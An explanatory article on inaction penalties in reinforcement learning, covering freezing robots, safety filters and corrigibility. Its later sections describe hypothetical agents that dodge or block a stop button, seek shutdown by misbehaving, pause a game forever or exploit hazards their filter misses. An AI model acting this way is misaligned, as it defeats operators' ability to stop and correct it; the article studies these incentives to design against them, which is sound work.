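# Penalising inaction so that a safety-constrained agent does not freeze

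## Why an agent told to be safe may do nothing

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards, an inaction penalty is a term in the reward function that lowers the score for doing nothing. Designers usually add one after they have penalised an agent for accidents and found that it avoids them by doing nothing. But an agent pushed to act may take risks or shortcuts that its designer would have wanted it to refuse. Both problems come from how the agent scores its options.

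### Agents, policies and returns

An agent here is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot or a language model that can either answer a question or decline to. At each time step, the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and the reward function, which the designer wrote, returns a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state it might be in.

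Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, uses the example of a recycling robot. At every step the robot searches for empty cans, waits for someone to bring it one, or goes home to recharge. Its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out during a search, the robot needs rescuing, which counts as a bad outcome. Doing nothing, which here means waiting, is an action with its own expected score, so an agent that maximises its expected score will do nothing whenever that action scores highest.

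An episode is one run of the task, ending when the agent finishes, fails or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many designers discount it by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen under a given policy. Anything the designer cared about but left out of the rewards has no effect on which policy has the highest expected return.

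A planner starts with a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each outcome, and computes a good policy from it. A learner starts without a model and has to estimate from experience what its actions lead to. A perfect planner and a learner with unlimited experience would do equally well, so the argument for standing still applies to both.

From here on, "inaction" means staying put, waiting, refusing or abstaining when the agent could be pursuing its task. Freezing is inaction that persists even though the designer would want the agent to act. Much inaction is not freezing. For example, a robot should wait for a lorry to pass before it steps off the kerb.

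### Two ways of stating safety

Rewarding the task alone does not produce a careful agent. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) trained agents to create or remove patterns in a simulated world and counted the disruption they caused along the way as side effects. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals. After that, the agents kept improving at the task but got no safer. Designers therefore have to add safety to the objective, which they commonly do in one of two places.

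One way to build in safety is through the reward. The designer attaches a large negative reward, called a failure penalty, to every accident, and the agent maximises the total. This puts accidents and achievements on a single scale, so the size of the penalty determines how much achievement outweighs an accident. When *SafeLife 1.0* varied the size of its side-effect penalty, the results showed a trade-off between performance and safety, and even the results at the safer end were still quite poor.

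The other option is to keep safety separate from the reward, by writing a second function that counts safety costs and capping the total. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) gives the usual definition, that a policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most a threshold τ. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that meet this limit. Researchers call this set-up a constrained Markov decision process. For example, one of the algorithms compared in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) had to keep its discounted cost at or below 0.01.

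Doing nothing can be the agent's best option under either arrangement. With a failure penalty, this happens when every way of acting has a negative expected return and standing still scores zero. With a cost limit, standing still has zero cost if it is harmless, so it always meets the limit. It is then the best option the agent knows of when no policy that earns any reward meets the limit, or when the agent has not found one that does. The 2022 definition comes with an assumption that the agent already has a policy whose cost is below the limit by some margin, so that it has something safe to fall back on while it explores. The paper suggests getting this policy by imitating experts, or by training first on cost alone. Where standing still is harmless, it would serve as that policy without any training.

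This does happen in practice. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (2024) ran SAC, a widely used learning algorithm, in several simulated environments with catastrophic states. In two of them the agent learned to avoid the catastrophic states but never learned the task, though the result does not show that it stayed still. In another it learned the task but visited catastrophic states while doing so. A milder form of the problem is delay. In the 2024 comparison with the 0.01 limit, the constrained agent's final policy took about 80 steps to do what an unconstrained learner did in 47 to 50, and the agent was still not entirely safe while learning. Roboticists call an extreme case the freezing robot problem, in which a planner in a moving crowd rates every path forward as unsafe and stops.

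### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists ran into the same gap decades earlier, in programs that have no rewards. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport (1977) found that to show that several processes running at once would behave correctly, he needed to prove two different kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The usual paraphrase, which Manolios and Trefler also credit to him in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, is that nothing bad ever happens and that something good eventually does. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) described the distinction as one between what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

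*A liveness example in TLA+* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) uses traffic lights to show the difference between safety and liveness. A light that shows green in both directions at once breaks a safety property, and a light stuck on red breaks a liveness property. The stuck light will never cause a crash by sending two streams of cars into each other, but it is useless to the driver waiting at it.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops just repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which the run cannot satisfy the property, however it continues. Never hitting a car is a safety property, because nothing a robot does after a collision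 can undo it. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. Eventually crossing the road is a liveness property, because however long a robot has waited on the kerb, it might still cross.

They show in their paper that a safety property can only forbid things and can never require that something eventually happen. They also prove that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, "the robot gets across without hitting anything" splits into "it never hits anything" and "it eventually gets across". A designer who writes down only the first omits the only part of the task that a motionless robot fails.

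Mutual exclusion requires that two processes never be in their critical sections, the parts of their code that use a shared resource, at the same time. Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm satisfies this requirement trivially if no process ever enters its critical section. He therefore adds a fairness requirement, which is roughly that a process must keep taking steps if it can. He lets a process halt for good in its noncritical section, where it is not trying to use the shared resource, so requiring action also involves deciding where inaction is acceptable.

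An inaction penalty in reinforcement learning resembles a fairness requirement for programs, but it lacks a guarantee that fairness provides. In *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, Lamport (2019) counts a liveness requirement as a fairness requirement only if every stretch of behaviour that has been safe so far can continue in a way that is both safe and live. A program that has been safe so far therefore never has to break its safety rules in order to act. A robot with an inaction penalty, however, may be standing somewhere safe from which every route to its goal carries a risk, and it will keep accumulating the penalty while it stays there.

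### When standing still is harmless

Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), an issue of a software newsletter, says that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, because it never does anything bad. Lamport's 2019 definition nearly proves this. On his definition, a safety property holds of a run exactly when it holds of every version of that run in which the system halts at some point and repeats its last state forever. So if there is any safe run from a given starting state, halting immediately is also safe. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a guide to Lamport's specification language, makes the same observation about single steps. A step that changes nothing can never break an invariant (a condition that must hold in every state), but it can prevent the system from reaching a good state.

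This doesn't carry over directly to robots. In the proof, the whole system halts, including the surroundings, but when a robot halts, everything around it keeps moving. If a car has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, its controller may be doing nothing, but the lorry behind can still hit it.

The argument therefore holds only if idleness is itself harmless, meaning that nothing the agent's surroundings might do while it stays stopped can bring about the bad outcome. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) defines a safe set, which makes this condition checkable. The paper represents danger as negative reward, and a safe set is a closed collection of state-and-action pairs, none with a negative reward, such that an agent acting within the set never ends up with only dangerous actions left. This definition is needed because an action can look harmless now and still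 lead to a state with no way out. Idleness is harmless in a given state if the agent could repeat the "stay" action from there indefinitely without leaving such a set. A robot can therefore be safe standing still on a kerb but in danger doing so five steps later, in the middle of a carriageway.

Deadlines are another case where the environment changes even if the agent does nothing. Formally, "the robot gets across within 50 steps" is a safety property, because by step 51 any failure is visible and can't be undone. Lamport says the same of a promise that something will happen within a billion years. The newsletter also lists "respond within 100ms" as a safety property, which is hard to reconcile with its claim about systems that do nothing. An idle server would violate that property after 100ms, because the clock is part of the environment and keeps running when the server stops. For tasks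 with a time limit, the strict definitions therefore class nearly every requirement as a safety property. A looser distinction still holds between requirements that forbid an outcome and requirements that demand one, and an agent that stays on a harmless kerb can meet all of the first kind while ignoring the second.

### A robot at the kerb

Suppose a robot at the side of a road has an episode of 50 steps in which to cross. It receives a reward of 10 for crossing successfully and −1,000 for a collision, which ends the episode. Traffic cannot reach the kerb, so waiting there is safe. Rewards are not discounted, and there is no penalty for inaction. The robot can cross at once, which takes 5 steps and has a 0.02 probability of collision. It can wait 10 steps for a better gap and then cross, which lowers the probability to 0.012. Or it can stay at the kerb until the episode ends.

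| Policy | Steps | Probability of collision | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 5 | 0.02 | −10.2 |
| Wait for a better gap, then cross | 15 | 0.012 | −2.12 |
| Never cross | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The first figure is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or 9.8 − 20. The second is 0.988 × 10 − 0.012 × 1,000, or 9.88 − 12. Zero beats both, so the robot stays on the kerb. Discounting would not get it moving: if the reward or the penalty arrives at the end of the crossing, γ = 0.99 shrinks the two losses to about 9.7 and 1.8, and they are still losses. (A fixed charge for every step would change the comparison, since the three policies last for different lengths of time.)

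The robot's estimates and arithmetic are correct, and it has picked the best of the three policies by the only standard it has. That standard also has some merit. A thousand robots that waited for the better gap would make 988 deliveries and have 12 collisions, and most people who saw those figures would want the robots kept off the road.

However, the designer presumably built the robot to cross roads, and the case for staying put depends on the value of 10 given to a crossing. If a crossing were worth a little over 12.1, waiting for the gap and then going would be better than staying put. Setting off at once would be better than staying put only if a crossing were worth more than about 20.4. The designer may have chosen 10 after judging that one collision is as bad as a hundred crossings are good, but could equally have picked a round number without much thought. Whether the robot is freezing,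 in the sense of staying still when its designer would want it to move, depends on whether the 10 reflects what the designer thinks a crossing is worth.

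## Finding out what keeps the agent still

The robot at the kerb stays put because of its rewards, and a higher reward for crossing would get it moving. Other agents stand still for reasons unrelated to reward. A robot in a busy hall may predict a collision on every route, or a safety component may cancel every command to move. All of these robots look the same to an observer, but an inaction penalty that helps one can make another more dangerous, so the designer needs to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

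### Five causes and a test for each

| What keeps the agent still | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The reward ranks idleness highest | Score idling and acting by hand | Idling has the higher expected return |
| The cost limit leaves no useful policy | Relax the limit and retrain | The agent acts, but at a cost above the old limit |
| The learner is stuck although a better policy exists | Start training from a competent policy | The agent keeps acting and outscores idling |
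| Predictions make every path look unsafe | Give the planner people's true future positions | The planner finds a path |
| A safety filter blocks motion | Log the proposed and the executed actions | The policy proposes motion and the robot stops |

Checking the safety filter's log takes the least effort, so it makes sense to start there. A safety filter checks each action the agent chooses and substitutes another if the check fails. If the log shows that the policy chose forward motion and the filter replaced it with a stop, the filter is keeping the agent still. A log with no interventions does not rule out the filter as the cause, because a policy trained with a filter may have learned to propose only actions the filter accepts, including staying still. Retraining in simulation without the filter would show whether this has happened.

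Scoring by hand takes some arithmetic but no retraining. To see the problem with the reward for the robot at the kerb, the designer has to score an idle run, a successful run and a run that ends in a collision, then weight the last two by how often each happens. An easy mistake is to compare the idle run only with the successful one, which makes the reward look fine.

If the agent starts to act once the designer relaxes the cost limit, the next step is to measure the new policy's cost. A cost above the old limit suggests that the limit was ruling out useful behaviour, though a better policy might still fit under it. If the cost is below the old limit, the limit already allowed a useful policy and the learner had failed to find it.

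The designer can also test directly whether the learner is stuck by starting training from a competent policy, such as a hand-written controller or an imitation of a human operator. If the agent keeps acting with further training and scores better than an idle one, the earlier learner was stuck. If it drifts back to idleness, the reward or the limit probably favours idleness.

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, give an example of a learner that missed a good policy. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal in an arena 1.5 m square with one obstacle in it. It received +10 for arriving and −10 for hitting the obstacle, and a collision did not end the episode, so the penalties could pile up. The SAC algorithm ended with returns near zero and never learned to reach the goal. But when a filter corrected the robot's steering early in training and then gradually withdrew,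 the same algorithm earned the maximum return. (The robot drove at a fixed speed by default, so this was a failure to learn the task and not literal stillness.)

An agent can freeze for more than one reason, so the tests are worth repeating after each repair. Changing the incentives can help when the problem lies in the reward, the limit or the training. It does not fix bad forecasts or blocking filters, because the reward function does not affect what a forecast contains or which actions a filter rejects.

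### Forecasts that close every path

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause defined the freezing robot problem in 2010 to include robots that make needless evasive manoeuvres as well as robots that stop. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains how a planner gets into this state. Many planners forecast each pedestrian separately with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates a person's position and velocity and how uncertain that estimate is. New observations keep the uncertainty small, but there are none for future positions, so each step of the forecast adds to the uncertainty.

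Suppose the planner's estimates of a pedestrian's position and speed have standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.3 m/s. Even if the pedestrian never changes speed, the standard deviation of their position after *t* seconds is √(0.1² + (0.3*t*)²), which is 0.32 m after one second and 1.5 m after five. A planner that keeps two standard deviations clear on either side must therefore avoid a 6 m stretch for one person at five seconds. With a handful of people, these regions overlap and leave no path. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, add that a robot in this position may also swing back and forth between two directions.

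Better forecasts may not be enough to stop a robot from freezing. Some planners keep the uncertainty in the forecast at the level of sensor noise, on the assumption that the robot will replan before the error matters. According to Trautman, this works if the crowd is sparse enough, but in a dense crowd the robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where everyone will walk. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot goes round the whole row, although they would have moved apart to let it through. In one of his cafeteria runs, the robot swerved so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

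One test is to give the planner the pedestrians' true future positions. If the robot then moves, uncertainty about those positions was causing the freeze. If it still freezes, there may be no safe path, or the planner may not be accounting for people's willingness to make room. Replaying recorded pedestrians cannot separate these two explanations, because recorded people do not react to a robot. A better check is to have a person drive the robot by remote control through a similar crowd. If the operator gets through safely, the planner probably missed a path.

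### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman's solution was to forecast the robot and the people jointly. His model, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's path and one over the robot's, then multiplies them by a factor for every pair of agents at every time step. Trautman, Ma and colleagues give this factor in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* as 1 − α·exp(−*d*/2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between the two agents, *h* sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 when the agents are far apart, so it has little effect, but it falls to 1 − α when they are in the same place, which makes that combination of paths less likely.

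Joint forecasting can reopen a path when, for example, two people walk towards the robot with slightly too little space between them. If the planner forecasts them separately, it predicts that both will walk straight on and the gap will stay closed. A joint forecast gives a low probability to a future in which all three go straight, because they come too close together. A future in which each person shifts a little and the robot passes between them can be more probable, since a small sidestep is only slightly unusual. The robot finds the most probable joint future, takes the first step of its own path in it, observes the crowd again and recalculates.

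Trautman and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with a robot that wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. Over about three months, they recorded 488 runs in which the robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot. A planner that forecast people separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the joint planner. A simpler joint planner, which forecast each person's path more crudely, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. Modelling cooperation therefore seems to have mattered more than forecasting individuals well.

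The planner with separate forecasts tended to creep along the walls rather than stand still. The team interpreted this as a form of freezing, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do it safely. A simpler planner that could only drive straight ahead or brake did literally freeze. It was safe by design, but it stopped making progress once the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

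These results support joint prediction, with some reservations. An unsafe rate of 19% is high for a machine that moves among people, and human operators had no unsafe runs in 85 attempts. Above 0.8 people per square metre, every planner consistently failed. An operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot, and the team thought this had probably influenced the crowd. The method also depends on people noticing the robot and making way for it. The team remarked that a completely stopped robot is hard to read, because it might be waiting for someone or switched off. The joint planner kept the robot turning on the spot while it searched for a way through.

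A robot can also ask people to move, though this, like the other repairs, does not change the value of standing still. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier rule-based system that cleared its path with speech, arm movements and light touch, and reports that it solved freezing problems and improved people's perception of the robot.

### Pacing mismatch and freezing zones

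Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that robots freeze because they misjudge how willing people are to share space. This misjudgement can make a robot too cautious, as when an autonomous car creeps across a junction, or too aggressive, as when a robot merges too quickly into a stream of pedestrians. They consider the usual view among roboticists, that freezing happens only in very dense crowds, too narrow. They cite a cafeteria study in which performance had already fallen by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, below the density at which a robot stopped moving in another study.

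Their example is a doorway wide enough for a robot and a pedestrian to pass through together from opposite sides. Each has a preferred path and some flexibility, meaning willingness to depart from that path. They compare three ways of planning the robot's route:

- The robot forecasts the pedestrian first and then plans around the forecast. The pedestrian appears to walk straight through the door without leaving any room, so the robot dodges unnecessarily.
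- The robot plans both paths together but keeps the pedestrian's flexibility fixed at its value in open space. It then forecasts that the pedestrian will slow down and dart through the door, and plans an equally aggressive dash for itself.
- The robot also forecasts how both agents' flexibility will change near the door. Both adjust early and pass through side by side.

Sun and colleagues call the case study anecdotal, and it has one robot, one pedestrian and no reported success rates. It illustrates their claim that planners must model changing flexibility, but it does not rule out other approaches. The overaggressive dash still matters for the choice of remedy. A designer who saw only the dodging robot might add a reward for speed, and the robot, which already misjudges people, would then be rewarded for rushing at the door.

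*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) steers the robot away from places where it is likely to freeze. It tracks pedestrians with a depth camera and picks out those who are moving closer to the robot. It then predicts where these people will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape that contains all these positions. If the robot is about to enter this zone and come too close to someone, the system turns it by a small angle, where possible sending it behind the nearest pedestrian. Above one person per square metre, the system switches to a learned collision-avoidance policy.

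In simulation, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. When the pedestrian started 3 m away, three earlier methods froze in every trial, meaning that the robot got stuck or oscillated for more than 10 seconds. From 4 m away, they froze in 81–100% of trials. Frozone never froze at either distance. The difference was smaller in busier scenes. With 15 pedestrians in a corridor, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the best of the others. In one scene with five pedestrians, an earlier method did slightly better than Frozone.

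Frozone and the cafeteria study seem to disagree about whether a robot needs people's cooperation to avoid freezing. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say it doesn't at densities of up to one person per square metre, but the cafeteria study's forward-only planner froze at roughly half that density. This may be partly because Frozone can steer around people, while the cafeteria planner could only brake. But Sathyamoorthy and colleagues measured freezing rates with a single pedestrian, so their figures don't show how often Frozone would freeze in a crowd. They also concede that without cooperation their method can reduce freezing but not eliminate it.

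### Filters that stop the robot at an obstacle

A safety filter can halt a robot even when the forecasts are good and the policy is sensible. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a number *h* that stays at or above zero as long as the robot is safe. For a round obstacle, a common choice is *h* = *d*² − *r*², where *d* is the robot's distance from the obstacle's centre and *r* is the distance it must keep. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero. Among the velocities that meet this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's output.

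Suppose a small robot can move in any direction, *r* is 1 m, and the goal lies directly behind the obstacle. The policy commands 1 m/s straight towards the goal. If *h* may fall at a rate of at most *h*, the highest speed the filter allows towards the obstacle is (*d*² − 1)/(2*d*). That is 0.75 m/s at a distance of 2 m, 0.42 m/s at 1.5 m, 0.10 m/s at 1.1 m and zero at 1 m. At 1 m the filter would still allow the robot to move sideways, but the policy does not command that, and the permitted velocity closest to the commanded one is zero. The robot stops at the edge of the safe region and stays there, even though every part of it is working as designed.

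A nudge is enough to free a robot stuck at a round obstacle. Once the robot is slightly off the line to the goal, its requested velocity has a small component along the edge, and it slides round. After the same nudge at a long flat wall, the robot returns to where it was, because that is the direction of the goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) proves that, when a controller combines a barrier function with a second function that draws the robot towards its goal, such resting points can be stable even in simple systems. It also modifies the controller to avoid resting points at the edge of an obstacle, but leaves non-convex obstacles to future work. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates every possible resting point for a broad class of systems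 and shows how to choose a controller parameter so that the unwanted ones disappear or stay close to the target.

A filter can also favour steering over braking. Guerrier and colleagues built one that penalises a change of speed 500 times as heavily as a change in turning rate. This should help a robot that approaches an obstacle at an angle. If the robot faces the obstacle squarely, however, turning does not immediately change its distance from the obstacle, so at that moment the filter can only brake, and the policy has to make the robot turn.

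Other work tries to make interventions rarer. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses a filter that allows a step only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards. Each action lasts for several steps, so the filter can interrupt one partway through. To prevent that, the researchers checked the whole action in advance. If the action failed this check, one method tried random alternatives until it found a safe one, and another moved the action's target to a nearby point that the robot could reach without a collision.

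When a simulated robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person, the filter alone intervened in 2.5% of steps, and either method cut this to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and moving the target reduced it slightly. In simulated driving tasks, random replacement worked less well because it often failed to find a safe action.

Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean fewer stalls. If neither method finds a safe action, the robot executes a neutral one, which can mean standing still. Moving the target also shortens a straight line until it is clear of obstacles, so if the goal is directly behind an obstacle, the new target would be on the near side. The robot would brake less abruptly but could still end up in the same place.

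### What an inaction penalty does to these stalls

In the round-obstacle example, a step cost, which subtracts a fixed amount at every time step, does not change the behaviour of a controller that always aims straight at the goal. The robot stays at the edge while its score falls. A learning agent might request more speed, but at 1 m from the centre the filter reduces a request for 10 m/s to zero, just as it does one for 1 m/s. The agent may also try a sideways command and find a way round the obstacle, in which case the penalty has helped. But it has the same incentive to exploit any hazard that the filter does not cover. The filter used by Thumm and colleagues did not cover pressing the wrong button, and agents trained with it still pressed wrong buttons.

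Even without an inaction penalty, a policy can learn to choose actions that its filter has to correct. Guerrier and colleagues trained a policy behind a filter that corrected its actions near the obstacle, without an extra penalty for needing correction. The policy learned to reach the goal, but when they switched the filter off, it drove through the obstacle. The part of the agent that estimates future reward had assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle, because the filter had kept the agent from experiencing what happened there. An inaction penalty would give such a policy a further reason to take the direct route, and the danger would stay hidden until someone removed or loosened the filter.

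Penalising the agent for triggering the filter is not a reliable remedy either. When Thumm and colleagues subtracted 0.01 for each intervention, the agent triggered the filter as often as before. When they subtracted 0.1, it learned to avoid triggering the filter above all else, and its performance collapsed. Guerrier and colleagues penalised a policy for departing from the filter's suggested action without enforcing that action, and the policy learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The policy trained with the gradually fading filter did better, and it avoided the obstacle even with the filter switched off.

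An inaction penalty is a poor remedy for bad forecasts because it makes the robot accept more risk everywhere, including in places where its forecasts are right. Suppose a robot has to cross a hall for the same rewards as the robot at the kerb. It estimates the probability of a collision at 0.02, so it too expects −10.2 from crossing and stays where it is. But the true probability is 0.001. A correct forecast would raise the expected return to 9.99 − 1, or 8.99, and the robot would set off without an inaction penalty.

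Suppose the designer leaves the forecast unchanged and adds a penalty of 10.3 for ending the episode without having crossed. The robot sets off here too, but it now accepts any crossing with an estimated collision probability up to about 0.02, where its previous limit was about 0.01. If an estimate of 0.015 is accurate in another hall, the robot would have stayed put under the old reward but will cross under the new one, with about 15 collisions in every thousand attempts.

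## Deciding which inaction to penalise

If tests show that the reward is causing a stall, penalising every step the agent spends doing nothing would also discourage appropriate inaction. It would give a car a reason to avoid waiting at a red light, and a robot a reason to avoid waiting for an operator to answer its call for help or staying still after an order to stop.

The robot from the kerb example is now at a crossing where the light will stay red for another 30 steps. As before, it gets 10 for crossing and −1,000 for a collision. Crossing on green is safe, and crossing on red has a 0.01 probability of collision. Without an inaction penalty the robot waits, because its expected reward is 10 for crossing on green and 9.9 − 10, or −0.1, for crossing on red. A penalty of 0.5 per step takes 15 off the reward for waiting, which lowers it to −5, while crossing on red stays at −0.1. (The penalty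 during the crossing itself is about the same either way.) The robot now crosses on red, although it was never freezing and would have crossed on green without the penalty.

### Four ways to narrow the penalty

The designer can list situations in which the agent may wait without penalty, such as a red light, a pedestrian on the crossing or a stop order. The reward function then needs a reliable signal for each one. Any list will have gaps, such as a fallen tree across the road, and an exemption that is too broad lets the agent avoid acting. For example, if all waiting near traffic lights is exempt, a robot can stand at a green light without penalty.

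A grace period needs less information, because the designer only has to set a timer and estimate roughly how long justified waits last. The agent can wait without penalty for, say, 20 steps and is penalised for waiting after that. But the robot still receives a penalty of 5 at a 30-step red light, and a freezing robot can roll forward a few centimetres to restart the timer. Restarting the timer only after real progress prevents this. The agent also has to observe the timer, since otherwise it gets different rewards at moments it can't tell apart.

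A more precise rule penalises idleness only when a safe advance was available, which has to be checked at every step. A safety filter already makes a similar judgement, so the designer could penalise the agent for standing still whenever the filter would have allowed it to move forward. In simulation, the designer can instead copy the current state, try the advance and see what happens. Either way, the check has to look several steps ahead, because stepping off a kerb may be safe even when crossing the road is not. Errors in the check also become errors in the reward. If the check misses a cyclist, the agent is penalised for braking, and if it rates every path through a crowd as unsafe, the agent is not penalised for freezing.

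Asking for help needs its own penalty, because it uses someone else's time. If the step penalty accumulates while the robot waits for an answer, asking becomes a poor choice when the operator is slow. If asking carries no penalty, the robot may ask at every kerb. Suppose an operator can always find a safe gap and each call carries a penalty of 3. The robot's expected return at the kerb is then 7 for calling, 0 for staying put and −2.12 for waiting for a better gap on its own, so it calls. If the penalty were above 10, it would stay on the kerb. To set the penalty, the designer has to estimate what the operator's time is worth and, if the help sometimes fails, how often it works. Designers face a similar problem when they score a language model for abstaining.

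A designer can combine these rules, for example by explicitly exempting inaction that follows a stop order, setting a penalty for each call for help and allowing a grace period for all other inaction. The exemption for stop orders deserves the most care, because a mistake there gives the agent a reason to work against its supervisors.

### What a stop order costs the agent

Suppose an operator pauses the robot for 100 steps while a penalty of 0.5 per step keeps running. The pause adds a penalty of 50, so the robot gains by preventing it in any way that adds less than 50. It could take a 99-step detour to stay away from the operator, or block the stop button if it has learned how. Even an action that only halves the chance of a pause is worthwhile if it adds a penalty of less than 25. The robot can behave like this without any instinct for self-preservation, as long as it can predict the pause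 and has some way of influencing it.

If the stop order ends the episode instead of pausing it, the robot instead has an incentive to be stopped. A robot with 50 steps left on the kerb would avoid 25 in penalties by getting someone to switch it off immediately, and misbehaving might be the quickest way to do that.

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions even without a step cost, because an interruption loses it the reward it would have earned. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This halves the expected reward from a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors and sort. The interruptions change which job the robot learns to do,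 even though it never resists them.

The simplest remedy is to suspend the step cost while the stop order is in force. The designer also has to suspend discounting and the episode's time limit. If discounting continues at γ = 0.99, a 100-step pause shrinks a later reward of 10 to about 3.7, so the robot would still give up as much as 6.3 in reward to avoid the pause.

Suspending the penalty during a pause can also make pausing attractive. Waiting 10 steps at the kerb for a better gap in the traffic incurs a penalty of 5 at the ordinary rate but none during a pause, so the robot gains up to 5 if someone pauses it at the right moment. The problem is worse if the agent can pause itself. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris for ever to avoid losing. The penalty should therefore stop only in response to a signal that the operator alone can send.

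### Compensating the agent

Another remedy leaves the loss in place and compensates the agent for it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from a scenario in which a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. This gives the AI a motive to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing that motive by making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

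Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this idea in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action *a*, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers supply one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. (A utility function, like a return, gives outcomes a score for the agent to maximise.) The combined function is:

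- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(*a*) if somebody does, where f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*]

Here E[…] is the expected value conditional on what follows the bar. The correction f adds what the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts what it expects after one. Suppose the robot expects a return of 8 if it carries on and −42 if the operator pauses it for 100 steps. The correction is then 50, so the robot expects 8 in both cases. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not accept even a tiny loss of normal utility just to change the probability of a press.

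The correction has to match the loss closely. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will sacrifice other rewards to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will sacrifice other rewards to get the button pressed, and might deliberately do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it. A fixed bonus for obeying stop orders will therefore be wrong whenever the agent's prospects change.

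Even an exact correction has side effects. In an example from the same paper, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. Since the agent receives that same amount when the button is pressed, it scores 10 for building the arm, which gives it an incentive to have itself switched off after a bad outcome.

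The agent also has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will put no effort into making the machines respond to a stop order, because the correction cancels any loss this omission would cause it in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix the coin problem, but they considered the problem of maintaining the shutdown mechanism harder.

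They were also sceptical of a separate penalty for tampering with the button, because the agent would keep its motive and search for methods that the penalty's definition did not cover. They concluded that the problem remained wide open. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later tested an agent in several toy universes and proved that it was corrigible, meaning that it cooperates with correction, in a broader range of them. The proof assumes that each universe meets certain conditions, so it does not settle whether a trained robot would behave the same way.

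*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that aim to be shut down, and argues that the danger of them manipulating people into doing it is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. If such an agent can reach its own off-button, it will press it. This may be a useful safeguard in a dangerous system, but a delivery robot that switches itself off at a kerb is no more useful than one that freezes there.

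### Learning as if nobody had interfered

Orseau and Armstrong change what the agent learns from an interruption and leave its reward unchanged. They treat a stop order as temporarily replacing the agent's policy. When the operator presses a stop button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still, with probability θ, and otherwise follows its own. They call the agent safely interruptible if, as θ rises towards 1, its own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

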